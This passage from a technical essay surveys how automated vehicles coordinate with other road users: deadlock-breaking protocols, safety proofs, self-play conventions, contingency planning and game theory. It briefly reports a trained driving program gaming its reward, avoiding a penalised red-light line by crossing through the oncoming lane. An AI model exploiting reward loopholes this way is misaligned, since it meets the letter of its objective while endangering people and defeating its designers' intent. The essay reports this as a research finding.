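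If p is one half, the formula becomes (1 − q)/2 + q/2, which is one half for every value of q. So a car that tosses a fair coin has an even chance of ending the standoff in each round, without knowing the other car's protocol. The chance that the standoff lasts more than ten rounds, or half a minute at three seconds a round, is 1 in 1,024. The coin also helps in the three-car cycle. B cannot reverse, so its q is zero, but A has an even chance in each round of backing out and letting B and C through.

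This result depends on the two cars choosing independently. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and two copies of one program with the same seed would always make the same choice as each other. A human driver may also react to the ego vehicle, moving forward when it does and stopping when it stops, and so match it in every round. The remedy also suits only cars that are stationary or crawling, because at a fast merge the cars would crash in any round when both went.

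The coin is also unfair to the vehicle that uses it. If the other driver never yields, the deadlock ends only when the ego vehicle gives way, so the other driver always goes first.

Real cars don't share a clock that divides an encounter into rounds. Early Ethernet networks had a similar problem when two machines transmitted at once, and solved it by having each machine wait a random time before trying again. Two cars could do the same, each picking a random waiting time between zero and T seconds and going when it runs out unless the other car has already started. The attempt fails if the two waits end within d seconds of each other, where d is the time a car needs to notice that the other has moved. The probability of failure is 1 − (1 − d/T)². If d is half a second and T is 4 seconds, it is 23%. Raising T to 10 seconds reduces it to about 10%, but increases the average time until the first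 car goes from 1.3 to 3.3 seconds.

### The *Rules of the Road* protocol

Random back-off resolves a standoff after it forms. Cai and colleagues wanted rules that would keep all cars safe and moving from the start. They argue that a complete guarantee is impossible if one car's strategy is designed around guesses about the others, so they give every car the same protocol and prove properties of the traffic as a whole.

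The roads are grids. A car occupies one grid point between moves and passes over several during a move. It can go straight, turn or change lane, and can change speed only by limited amounts. Every junction has traffic lights, and a road has at most two lanes in each direction.

The cars play what the paper calls a quasi-simultaneous game, in which every car gets one turn in each time step and positions on the road determine the order. If all cars chose at the same instant, none could react to another, and an order fixed by the designer would be arbitrary. A car has precedence over those behind it that are travelling the same way, and cars that are level have equal precedence. Cars on different roads, or travelling in opposite directions, are not ranked against each other. Each car works out the order only for its own surroundings, and Cai and colleagues prove that these local orders never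 contradict one another.

Before its turn, a car picks an intended action. It compares the available moves against ten rules that the designers have ranked, and chooses the move that satisfies the most important ones. The car may not be allowed to carry out that action.

Two intended actions conflict if the cars would overlap, or if the rear car would have no safe fallback manoeuvre. The protocol's fallback, used if the main plan becomes unsafe, is to brake as hard as possible until the car stops. If a car wants to change lane and this conflicts with the intended action of a nearby car going the same way, it sends that car a request. It may do so only if the other car has equal or lower precedence and the lane change would be safe with the other car braking fully.

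Among cars linked by requests, the one with the highest token count wins, and the cars' ID numbers break ties. A car's token count is the number of consecutive time steps in which it has made no progress, and returns to zero when the car moves on. Suppose car A needs the right-hand lane and has made no progress for four steps, while car B, level with it in that lane, moved on in the last step. A sends a request and wins because its count is four and B's is zero. B has to brake, and A changes lane after a final safety check. If B kept losing, its count would rise until it won, so no car has to give way for ever.

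The safety theorem holds for traffic of any density. If every car starts with a safe back-up plan and follows the protocol, no two cars ever occupy the same grid point. The proof is by induction. In each time step, the protocol allows a car only moves that avoid a collision and preserve everyone's back-up plan, so every car starts the next step with a safe back-up plan.

The liveness theorem applies only to sparse traffic. Every car eventually reaches its destination if N < M − 1, where N is the number of cars in the road network and M is the number of grid points in its smallest loop, not counting junctions. This condition rules out a cycle of waiting, in which cars fill the streets round a block, each needs the space ahead, and none can move. Token counts can't break such a cycle, because they settle which car goes first and no car has a free space to move into.

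This bound is very strict for a real city. If a grid point is 5 metres long and the smallest block is 100 metres on each side, the loop has 80 points, so the theorem applies only if the entire city contains fewer than 79 cars. Cai and colleagues call the bound conservative, since it allows for the worst arrangement of cars and destinations.

They also ran 100 simulations of 250 time steps on each of three maps, with more cars than the theorem permits, and saw no collisions or deadlocks. By the end, an average of 77% of cars had reached their destinations on a straight road, 36% on a map of small city blocks and 43% on one of large blocks. Cars kept appearing throughout, so some had little time to arrive, and the low figures aren't evidence of undetected deadlocks. But the runs ended too early to establish that the remaining cars would have arrived.

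Both theorems require every car to use the protocol, and safety can fail if even one car doesn't. When A wins its request, it moves over expecting B to brake. If B comes from a company that never adopted the protocol, it will not answer the request, and the cars may collide if A changes lane anyway. But in ordinary following, a car still has a safe back-up plan behind one that doesn't use the protocol, as long as the car ahead doesn't brake harder than the model allows.

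Even a small difference between versions matters. Suppose one company's cars break ties in favour of the higher ID number and another's in favour of the lower. Two cars with equal counts may both conclude that they have won, and one then changes lane into the other's path. They may instead both conclude that they have lost. If neither then makes progress, both counts rise by one and the tie returns at the next step.

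Liveness can fail even when no one is in danger. A car that falsely reports a very high count would win every request. A car that breaks down in a single lane permanently blocks everyone behind it, whatever their counts. The protocol also assumes that messages always arrive and that cars have complete information about their surroundings. The model leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, and Cai and colleagues list them, along with imperfect sensing, as future work.

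This model doesn't cover the narrow street in Austin, because its cars never meet head-on in a single lane and, in the simulations, cannot reverse. The paper is useful for that street mainly because it treats progress as something to prove. Cai and colleagues contrast their work with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a well-known set of rules for keeping distance and yielding that does not guarantee progress.

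### Proofs that include human drivers

Human drivers will not count tokens, and *Safe Intersection Management for Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Hsieh and Kumar, 2018) presents a junction design that doesn't require them to. People obey traffic lights as usual, while automated vehicles request permission by radio from a computer at the junction, a form of roadside arbitration.

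The proof still needs human drivers to obey three rules near the junction:

- They keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.
- They enter on green, or on amber if they can no longer stop, and otherwise stop at the line.
- They turn right without a signal only when the nearest car on the path they are joining is far enough away to stop.

The safe distance is the distance covered at the speed limit during the human driver's reaction time, plus a constant for the size of the vehicle. If the follower is faster than the leader, the formula adds the difference between the squares of their speeds, divided by twice the driver's maximum braking. With a speed limit of 15 metres per second, a reaction time of one second and a constant of 5 metres, two cars both travelling at 10 metres per second need 20 metres between their positions, or about 15 metres of clear road. If the leader is stationary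 and maximum braking is 6 metres per second squared, a follower travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 28 metres between their positions.

The computer at the junction handles requests in order of distance, starting with the closest vehicle. It grants a request only if the vehicle's path doesn't cross a path already granted to another vehicle, or the path of a human driver who may be unable to stop when the light changes. It sets the traffic lights from the same list of paths, and keeps a light amber until every human driver who can't stop has gone through. An automated vehicle with a human driver behind it brakes no harder than the human can.

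The theorem assumes that no vehicles are in radio range at the start and that each arrives at a safe distance from the one ahead. If the human drivers obey their rules, and the automated vehicles, the permissions and the lights follow theirs, all vehicles remain safe from then on.

A single driver who runs a red light can cause a collision, because the computer allows for people who had a green light a moment ago and may not manage to stop, but not for someone who ignores red. It can therefore send an automated vehicle across at that moment. A driver who signals right and goes straight on causes a similar problem, because the computer infers human drivers' paths from their indicators. A tailgater can also hit the car ahead.

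The theorem does not guarantee progress either, even if everyone obeys the rules. Suppose an automated vehicle waits on a side road while a stream of cars passes on the main road. The waiting vehicle is the closest, so the computer considers its request first, but refuses it because the cars on the main road already have permission. The next car on the main road doesn't conflict with those cars, so it gets permission too. If the stream never breaks, the rules as published would leave the vehicle on the side road waiting indefinitely.

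The design is more tolerant than the *Rules of the Road* protocol of automated vehicles from companies that never adopted the radio messages. The system can accommodate these vehicles if they obey the lights and keep the distance required of human drivers.

*Towards Provably Safe Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-driven and Automated Vehicles* (Liu, Ma and Kumar, 2018), a companion paper, covers roads between junctions. It proves safety for a single lane and for several lanes with lane changes. The proofs again assume that human drivers keep a minimum distance, and that they change lane only if there is enough room both ahead and behind in the new lane. Automated vehicles infer the human drivers' intentions from their indicators. If a driver cuts into a gap that is too short, the car behind may be unable to stop in time, and the proofs no longer apply. These proofs, too, cover safety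 but not liveness.

The paper states that people do not drive this way and that they trade safety for traffic flow, for example by following too closely. One premise of the proofs is therefore false for some drivers on any busy road. The theorems are better read as describing which human mistakes the automated vehicles cannot compensate for than as predicting how often cars will crash.

Keeping these distances also reduces road capacity. In the companion paper's simulations, automated vehicles can brake at 8 metres per second squared and human drivers at 6. If an automated vehicle limits its braking to 6 to protect the person behind it, it needs nearly 5 extra metres at 15 metres per second when following a vehicle that can brake at 8. Liu and colleagues warn that provably safe mixed traffic may carry fewer vehicles than human traffic does today. They propose letting automated vehicles drive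 in tightly spaced groups. In their simulations, this raised the flow above that of all-human traffic only when automated vehicles made up a fairly large share of the traffic.

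## Conventions learned in simulation

Cai, Liu and their colleagues wrote their protocols by hand, but a program can also learn a protocol by trial and error in a simulator. In reinforcement learning, the program drives, receives a numerical reward for arriving and a penalty for crashing, and gradually shifts towards whatever earned more. The easiest way to supply other drivers is self-play, in which copies of the program drive the other cars. *TerraZero* (2026) describes the main advantage of self-play, which is that the traffic improves along with the program, so encounters get harder without anyone designing them. The drawback is that the program practises only with drivers that have learned exactly what it has.

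### How self-play settles on an arbitrary rule

When two cars meet on an unmarked lane, both must keep right or both must keep left. A new program might keep right 51% of the time because of its random starting values. Every car it meets in training is a copy of itself, so keeping right works slightly more often, and training strengthens the habit until the program almost always keeps right. A second program that starts at 49% ends up keeping left, so the two almost always fail when they meet.

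Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, call this "mutually incompatible symmetry breaking" and illustrate it with two chess players, one of whom offers a handshake and the other a fist bump. The American and Indian ambulance models had learned from different examples, but here the two programs can have the same code, streets and reward.

### Self-play and cross-play scores

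Suppose three developers each train a program, and a tester tries every pairing of the programs on that lane. The table gives the percentage of meetings in which both cars get past each other.

| | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 98 | 96 | 10 |
| Program B | 96 | 97 | 12 |
| Program C | 10 | 12 | 99 |

The self-play score is the average of the diagonal, (98 + 97 + 99)/3 = 98. The cross-play score is the average of the pairings between different programs, (96 + 10 + 12)/3, or about 39. When the two cars have different roles, such as turning left and going straight, Muglich and colleagues run each pair twice, swapping the roles, and average the results.

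Anyone choosing a program by its self-play score would pick C, the worst partner for the other two. The average of 39 is also a little misleading, because A and B coordinate almost perfectly with each other.

Muglich and colleagues trained five programs separately to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give hints about one another's cards. The programs averaged 24.0 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves and 4.0 when playing with each other. In Overcooked V2, a game about cooks sharing a kitchen, the averages were 162 and 7.

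One remedy is to train each program with copies of itself whose labels have been swapped, so that an arbitrary choice of colour or direction no longer helps. This raised the cross-play score in Hanabi to 21.6. It also works in a game where two players must pull the same one of three levers, because players who pull different levers can both move to the third. It fails with only two levers, and choosing a side of the lane presents the same problem. People have also already settled on a side, so a car that avoids arbitrary conventions will be no use to them.

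### Detailed rewards and randomised drivers

Developers can instead specify more of what good driving involves and make the simulated drivers differ from one another. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did both with a simulator called Gigaflow. One neural network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in 38,400 simulated worlds, each with up to 150 of these road users. The simulation covered 1.6 billion km, about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

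The reward covered reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, and staying centred in the lane and aligned with it. Running a red light or stop sign reduced the reward, as did harsh acceleration. The simulator set the weight of each item at random for every road user, so some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a rare few would drive against the traffic. Each road user received only its own weights, so it had to learn to cope with drivers whose priorities it couldn't see.

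The program does not have to work out which side of the road to drive on, because the lane rewards rely on the map, which specifies each lane's direction. The simulator also flipped its maps at random, which would keep the program from getting used to one side. The program later drove on both left-hand and right-hand roads in nuPlan, a benchmark built from recordings of human driving.

Without further training, the program beat the previous best results on nuPlan, Waymax and one other benchmark. In Waymax, which recreates scenes recorded by Waymo vehicles, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers examined each collision and judged that their program could have avoided five. Most of the others came from simulated cars swerving into its car or from scenes that began with two road users overlapping. The researchers were judging their own program, but published videos of the collisions.

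Their conclusion about CARLA, the third benchmark, is harder to accept. A third of the recorded faults there were gridlocks, which they attributed to CARLA's own traffic. That may be right, but two incompatible protocols also produce gridlock, and in that case the fault could be assigned to either side.

The best-known result, an average of 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents, comes from a self-play test, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026). It therefore describes traffic made up of the program's own copies. Random weights give those copies different priorities, but the copies may still settle who goes first in the same way. For example, if the network had learned to treat braking first as yielding, both its cautious and its reckless drivers would probably have done so.

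Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried a similar method on a map of their city, with networks about a tenth of the size and far less simulated driving. Their programs scored about 30 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Some of the failures came from loopholes in the reward. Their training simulator represented a red light as a line across the entering lane and penalized the car for touching it. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car avoided the line by driving through the oncoming lane. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a red-light violation differently.

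Training deliberately included no penalty at stop signs, because most such lines on the map were really yield lines. The program learned to stop there mainly when another vehicle was coming. That convention is efficient among copies of the program, but a human driver on the other road might expect a full stop. The program also got stuck with CARLA's scripted cars. When it pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, both would brake and neither would move again.

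This is only moderate evidence that hand-designed rewards are fragile. As far as Sisask and colleagues could tell, Gigaflow modelled red lights in much the same way, yet its program rarely ran them, and they cannot explain the difference.

### Anchoring to human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned reward terms in Gigaflow and consider such tuning laborious and brittle. Their reward is +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. With only this reward, a program might learn to arrive safely in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They prevent this by adding a small amount of human driving data, a method they call spiced self-play.

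They first train an imitation program to predict what a human driver would do next. Thirty minutes of data is enough, in the form of 200 nine-second clips of expert drivers at the wheel of Waymo vehicles. They then freeze this program and train a second one from scratch by self-play for 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, about 63 years of driving. The second program minimises

L + λ · D(τ ‖ π), where D(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) ln(τ(a)/π(a)).

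L is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as rewards rise. The imitation program assigns probability τ(a) to each action a, and the program in training assigns it π(a). D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and the weight λ is 0.075.

Suppose the imitation program yields 80% of the time at a junction and goes the other 20%. If the program in training does the same, D is zero. If it yields half the time, D is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If it yields 1% of the time, D rises to about 3.2. The penalty is largest when the program almost never does something people often do. It still leaves the program room to improve on the imitation program, which drives poorly. When each drove one car among replayed recordings of human traffic, the 30-minute version of the imitation program reached its destination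 without incident in 37% of runs, against 97% for the program anchored to it.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the programs on 10,000 recorded scenes that none had trained on. Each program drove one car while every other road user repeated its recorded movements. The first two columns of collision rates below come from this test, and the last column comes from scenes in which the program controlled every road user.

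| Program | Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Collisions among its own copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 6.1% |

Anchoring the program to half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and 30 hours of data did no better. The remaining collisions were also less severe. The car's speed changed by more than 15 mph in 2% of the anchored program's at-fault collisions, compared with 23% of the unanchored program's.

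*SPACeR* (2025) had already anchored self-play to a large model of human driving, so the main new finding is how little data anchoring needs. *TerraZero* argues that anchoring ties a program to recorded behaviour and keeps it from exploring freely. That restriction is largely intended when the goal is coordination, but the program also picks up the habits of the recorded drivers, in this case professionals employed to drive well.

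### What an at-fault collision measures

Cornelisse and colleagues count a collision as the program's fault if the program's car was moving towards the other vehicle and that vehicle was in front of it on impact. This sensibly excludes cases in which a replayed car hits the program's car from behind, because a replayed driver never reacts. But the rule depends only on geometry, so a car that pulls out of a side road into the path of one with priority, and gets hit in the side, would not be at fault.

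Subtracting at-fault collisions from all collisions leaves 0.6% for the unanchored program and 1.3% for the 30-minute anchored version, so the anchored car was struck about twice as often in collisions that did not count against it. It drives more patiently, taking 64 steps to finish a scene compared with 38 for the unanchored program, so it is probably more often in the path of a recorded car, which cannot brake for it as a real driver usually would.

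Replay can also make a program look better than it is. If a recorded driver stopped to let the original car through, that driver will also stop for a program that barges in, without reacting to it. The test shows whether a program's movements fit around what people did that day, but it cannot include any negotiation.

A program can also adapt to the kind of traffic used in its test. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some programs among replayed drivers. In that traffic, these programs had at-fault rates of 0.2 to 0.3%, lower than any in the table, but among copies of themselves their rates were 0.8 to 1.2%. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a single car with training in which copies of the program also drove up to ten surrounding cars, and found no consistent advantage from adding the copies across six simulated tests. Skills learned through self-play may not improve results in tests with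 simple traffic.

On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the at-fault rate of the 30-minute version rose to 2.6%, compared with 4.9% for unanchored self-play and 2.7% for imitation. Cornelisse and colleagues write that the anchored programs keep their lead there by the same margins, which is roughly true against self-play but not against imitation, where the rates are nearly equal. They attribute some of the collisions to replayed cars that cut in abruptly, and suggest further training against traffic chosen to cause trouble.

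### Cross-play between five copies of one method

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method, NOMAD, in cross-play. NOMAD takes a program that imitates human drivers in one city and retrains it by self-play on a map of another, with a KL penalty for straying from the original. It needs no recordings from the second city. In the main experiment, the program moved from Boston to Singapore, where traffic drives on the other side of the road, and its success rate at reaching destinations rose from 42% to around 90%.

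Wang and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and tried all 25 pairings, at many stages of training and for three moves between cities. Average success when programs from different runs met (cross-play) was never more than half a percentage point below self-play, so the runs had not each invented their own convention. They attribute this result, which contrasts sharply with Hanabi, to the shared human starting point. All five runs began from the same imitation program, and the penalty kept pulling them back towards it.

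That is good evidence that an anchor stops separate runs from diverging. It is much weaker evidence about separate companies, whose programs would not share the imitation program, the reward, the network design or the simulator. Two companies that anchored to human drivers in the same city might be compatible for the same reason, but a test of five seeds from a single developer doesn't establish that.

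The program succeeded less often when Wang and colleagues replaced the other cars with replayed recordings of drivers. They suggest that it had learned to merge and yield in ways that depend on the other car responding in kind. They also acknowledge that a map does not capture local driving culture. With a map, a program trained in Boston can drive on the correct side of the road in Singapore, but it still decides when to let another driver in as it learned to in Boston.

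BehaviorBench, a more varied test described in *CounterPlay* (2026), puts a driving program among eight fixed kinds of traffic, from cars that follow simple rules to replayed recordings. Even a program that passed with all eight would not have been tested with another company's software.

### Training with varied partners

The third approach assumes that strangers will follow different conventions and trains the program with many of them. ConventionPlay, a training method from Sriraman and colleagues, begins by training a population of programs in self-play and building their cross-play table. It then groups programs with similar rows. In the table above, A and B would form one group and C another. To train the next program, ConventionPlay chooses a group first and then a partner within it, so the two conventions come up equally often. If partners were drawn at random from the three, the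 program would meet C's convention only a third of the time. In one test with a very lopsided population, this rebalancing improved scores with new partners by up to 40%.

Earlier methods stopped about there and produced programs that always defer to their partner, which works if the partner never changes. But when two such programs meet, each waits for the other to commit. Sriraman and colleagues saw this deadlock in a simulated manufacturing task, and it resembles the case of the cars that each stopped for the other. So they add partners that can adapt to some of the conventions but not all, and train the final program against both kinds.

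In a repeated game where two players must choose the same action, the resulting program tries for three to six rounds to draw a stubborn partner towards a better convention before giving in. Most competing programs give in within one to three rounds. When some conventions were better than others, this probing gained 10 to 50% with adaptable partners and lost up to 5% with stubborn ones.

None of these tasks involves driving. The matching game lasts twenty rounds with the same partner, whereas a driver may meet another car once, for a few seconds. On a narrow street, a car could probe harmlessly by creeping forward half a metre, but at a fast merge there is no time for three wrong moves, and one could cause a crash. The method also depends on its first population. If the custom of flashing headlights to let someone through does not emerge in any training run, the final program will never practise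 responding to it.

### Racing drones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) tested a similar idea on real 220-gram drones racing through seven gates at up to 22 metres per second.

Four drones first trained together in simulation, each with its own network. They learned complementary racing lines and hardly ever collided. When each network then raced against copies of itself, average race completion, the share of the course flown before a crash, dropped to about 60%. Each network had learned its own line and relied on the other three to keep to theirs, so it coordinated poorly even with its own copies.

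The researchers then trained a new program against a league of varied opponents. It faced earlier versions of itself about three quarters of the time and one of 20 fixed programs the rest of the time. Some of the fixed programs flew for speed alone and ignored other drones, and the others came from groups that had trained together. In simulated races with up to eight drones, the league-trained program crashed 23% of the time on average, compared with 78% for programs trained alone. With eight drones, twice as many as in training, it completed only 56% of the course.

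The program then flew real races without further training. In races between four drones, it completed 91% of the course on average. It also raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion, though it had never trained against people. In five one-on-one races, it completed every lap, while Schaepper averaged 53% of the course. In four races where he flew against three drones, the drones averaged 92% and he averaged 58%. The only contact between him and a drone came in a one-on-one race.

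These results support the case for varied partners, because the physical drones had to cope with disturbed air and imperfect control. But the drones raced a human only nine times, and Schaepper was usually behind them, where they had little need to coordinate with him. Racing also leaves out much of what makes traffic difficult. Everyone flies the same way round a known course. A motion-capture system supplies each drone with the position and speed of all the others, whereas a car has to estimate them with its own sensors and may not see a cyclist behind a van. A drone that hangs back loses the race, so two drones are unlikely to get stuck waiting for each other at a gate, whereas two cars on a narrow street can.

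## Judging an unfamiliar road user during the encounter

An automated vehicle's program will eventually meet a driver whose habits it never encountered in training, however varied its training partners were. It then has a few seconds to predict what that driver will do next, often only from the movement of the other car.

### Reading intention from motion

*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* treats such movement as implicit communication, because it carries evidence about an intention that nobody can see. Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh that evidence. Take the crossroads again, where the ego vehicle arrived first and another car is approaching from the left at 10 metres per second. Suppose that 80% of drivers yield on roads like this, so the ego vehicle starts from a probability of 0.8. The other car is now 12 metres from the crossing point and has not slowed. Among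 drivers who end up yielding, say 20% are still at full speed that late, since stopping from there takes firm braking. Among drivers who don't yield, 90% are. The probability that this driver will yield is now

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.16 / 0.34 ≈ 0.47.

At 30 metres, seeing that the other car has not braked gives almost no evidence about whether its driver will yield, because even drivers who intend to yield don't need to brake that early. Useful evidence becomes available only when the car is little more than a second away.

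Measuring again a tenth of a second later adds very little, because a car at full speed in the first reading will almost certainly still be at full speed in the second. If the software treated the second reading as independent evidence, with the same likelihoods, its estimate would drop to 0.16. A third reading would lower it to 0.04, making the software nearly certain on the basis of what is effectively one observation.

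The likelihoods also hold only for particular drivers in a particular place. Where people brake late, perhaps 60% of those who yield are still at full speed at 12 metres, and the same calculation gives a 0.73 probability that the driver will yield. A headlight flash can mislead the ego vehicle more. If drivers who yield flash ten times as often as those who don't, one flash raises the probability of yielding from 0.47 to 0.90, even if this driver learned that a flash means "I'm coming through". Bayes' rule also divides probability only among the listed hypotheses, so the calculation treats a driver who has fallen asleep as one who has decided not to yield.

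The fall from 0.8 to 0.47 should not change whether a sensible planner crosses, because 0.8 was already too low. If a crash is a thousand times as bad as waiting, crossing at once is worthwhile only when the chance that the other driver carries on is below about one in a thousand. The estimate matters more for smaller choices, such as whether to creep forward and how early to slow down.

### Planning around the vehicle's own effect

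Creeping forward is useful partly because it changes what the other driver does. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls a planner passive if it predicts other people's behaviour independently of the ego vehicle's decisions, and active if it models their behaviour as a response to those decisions. A passive planner may wait at a busy merge for a gap that never appears, because its predictions don't account for drivers making room for a car that starts to move over.

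Game-theoretic planning is one way to include that response. The planner assigns each road user a score that rewards progress and penalises collisions, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of moves in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. *MAEAD* recommends this for merges, roundabouts and turns across traffic, where everyone adjusts at once. When one vehicle commits and the others respond, a leader-follower model (a Stackelberg game) fits better. In the earlier example, where a driver scored 2 for going first, 1 for going second and nothing if both went, a car that visibly commits to going scores 2 because the other driver's best reply is to wait. But if both cars' planners assume their own car is the leader, both go and neither scores anything.

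Engineers sometimes avoid leader-follower models for this reason, but Nash equilibria have a similar weakness because a game can have several. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds equilibria for vehicles with realistic steering and acceleration. In a three-car merge, it found four distinct equilibria, from aggressive to over-cautious, depending on how the researchers weighted each car's interests and the penalty for driving close together. Every car does well if all of them follow the same equilibrium.

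The researchers then let each simulated car follow a different equilibrium, and most of the tests ended in collisions. They expected replanning to help, so they had every car recalculate at each step from the others' latest positions, but almost all the scenarios still ended in a collision. The exceptions had simple geometry, such as a racetrack where the cars started far apart. The test was harsh because each car kept choosing the equilibrium that suited it best and assuming that the others would follow it too, whereas a person who sees that nobody is giving way will usually back down. Engle and colleagues suggest that mismatched equilibria may also explain crashes in which a driver "fails to judge other driver's path or speed", which made up at least 13% of American crashes in a 2013 report. That is a guess, since many of those drivers may simply have misjudged a speed.

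A planner can also fail when the other party departs from the one equilibrium the planner prefers. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated vehicle approaching a father and daughter at the kerb. The vehicle can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one equilibrium the vehicle keeps its speed and the family waits, and in another the vehicle stops and the family crosses. The vehicle prefers the first, but scores −50 if it keeps its speed and the family steps out. Stopping scores 0. If keeping its speed while the family waits were worth 5 points, a 10% chance that the family steps out would make the average score 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 50 = −0.5, which is worse than stopping. If both sides choose what is safest against anything the other might do, the vehicle stops and the family waits,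 so neither proceeds.

Neither approach gives the sensible outcome, in which the vehicle slows and the family waits. Lanzetti and colleagues obtain it by having each party prepare for the worst behaviour within a set distance of what it expects. A distance of zero gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and a very large distance gives the gridlock. Finding such a solution has no higher computational complexity than finding a Nash equilibrium. The engineer still has to choose the distance, and the family isn't computing an equilibrium. But by slowing, the vehicle protects itself against careless pedestrians without having to identify them.

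*Game-to-Real Gap* (2026) addresses the same concern, analysing how planning suffers when it relies on a conjectured game that is wrong about the other players. For an unfamiliar road user, the conjecture includes what they want, how well they can see the ego vehicle, and whether they are paying attention.

### One first movement and a branch for each hypothesis

In contingency planning, the vehicle chooses a first movement that works under every hypothesis about the other road user and prepares a separate continuation for each, to use once it knows more.

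Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching the crossroads at 8 metres per second, 20 metres from the edge, while the other car is 30 metres from the crossing point. A driver who intends to yield will start braking in 1.3 seconds. To stop comfortably at the edge, the ego vehicle has to start braking within 1.2 seconds, so at its present speed it would have to decide just before it could see whether the other driver brakes. If it first eases off to 7 metres per second, it can delay the decision until 1.7 seconds from now. By then a yielding driver has been braking for nearly 0.4 seconds and has lost about 1 metre per second, which good sensors can detect. The plan therefore starts with one shared movement, easing off, and then branches into stopping at the edge or driving across.

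*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) computes how long a vehicle can postpone choosing between a faster and a slower branch, by checking whether it could still reach the faster one under full acceleration and the slower one under full braking. *CoPlanner* (2025) samples several short first segments and several possible futures for each, then looks for a plan that works well across those futures. A planner may also favour the more likely future. In an overtaking example in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025), the vehicle steers away from the lane that the other car will probably take, but keeps a path available in case the guess is wrong.

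At a junction, a car's intention may be obvious within a second while a pedestrian hesitates for three. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) therefore replaces the single branching time with several, one for when each uncertainty resolves.

The most complete example of the approach is a system from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, December 2025) combines contingency planning with long-term goals, because a car that only avoids collisions can miss its motorway exit.

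The upper layer of their system handles goals and rules that engineers write in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always eventually return to the right-hand lane". From these it works out in advance which actions are forbidden, which the vehicle may take only finitely often, and which it must eventually take if the opportunity keeps coming up. The lower layer handles the next few seconds. It lists each road user's possible intentions, assigns probabilities to them, and solves a game in which every other road user responds to the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle minimises

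Σ b(θ) · J(θ),

where b(θ) is the probability of a combination of intentions θ and J(θ) is the cost of the ego vehicle's plan if that combination is the true one. Its steering and acceleration must be identical under every θ until the branching time. After that, the calculation assumes that it knows the true θ. The vehicle executes only the first step and then solves the whole problem again.

Such games are slow to solve, and much of the paper is about solving them faster. For a merge with three cars, planned 30 steps ahead, the new solver took 0.04 seconds on average, compared with about 0.4 seconds for the fastest existing solver. It ran 20 times a second on a small physical robot, which was required never to share a particular area with a second robot. Without the contingency game, the robot entered the area and was still there when the second robot arrived. With the game, it predicted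 the arrival and went elsewhere first.

The driving test simulated three cars on a straight motorway. The ego vehicle was planning to overtake a slow car, detected a fast car moving into the lane it needed, and waited. A conventional planner with a short horizon pulled out in front of the fast car and forced it to brake. The test covered only this scenario, and the other cars obeyed the traffic rules throughout.

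The upper layer's guarantee that the vehicle meets its goals also depends on other road users behaving as the specification assumes, for example by leaving an area when asked. Schweppe and Schmuck activate some of the rules about where the vehicle must not go only when the probability of the relevant situation exceeds a threshold, so an unlikely intention may impose no such restriction. They also multiply the probabilities of different road users' intentions as though the intentions were independent. If two drivers each yield with probability 0.8, this gives a 0.64 chance that both yield, but the true chance is 0.8 if the driver behind copies the one in front.

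Any contingency plan also needs the other party to reveal their intention in time. The 2026 review notes that the plan's branches can separate only once the planner can tell them apart. A driver who wants to go first can exploit this by holding a steady speed until the ego vehicle has to choose the branch in which it stops. This avoids a crash, but the ego vehicle gives way to someone who might have been willing to wait.

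### A guarantee from past errors

Conformal prediction works with any program that predicts where other road users will go, and uses the program's past errors to work out how far to trust it. It doesn't need the likelihoods used in Bayes' rule or the scores used in game theory, both of which may be wrong for an unfamiliar road user.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the simplest version. An engineer collects n past encounters that played no part in training the predictor and records the error in each, such as the distance between where the software expected the other car to be after two seconds and where it was. These are the calibration errors. The engineer sorts them from smallest to largest and, for a permitted failure rate α, picks the error at rank

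⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

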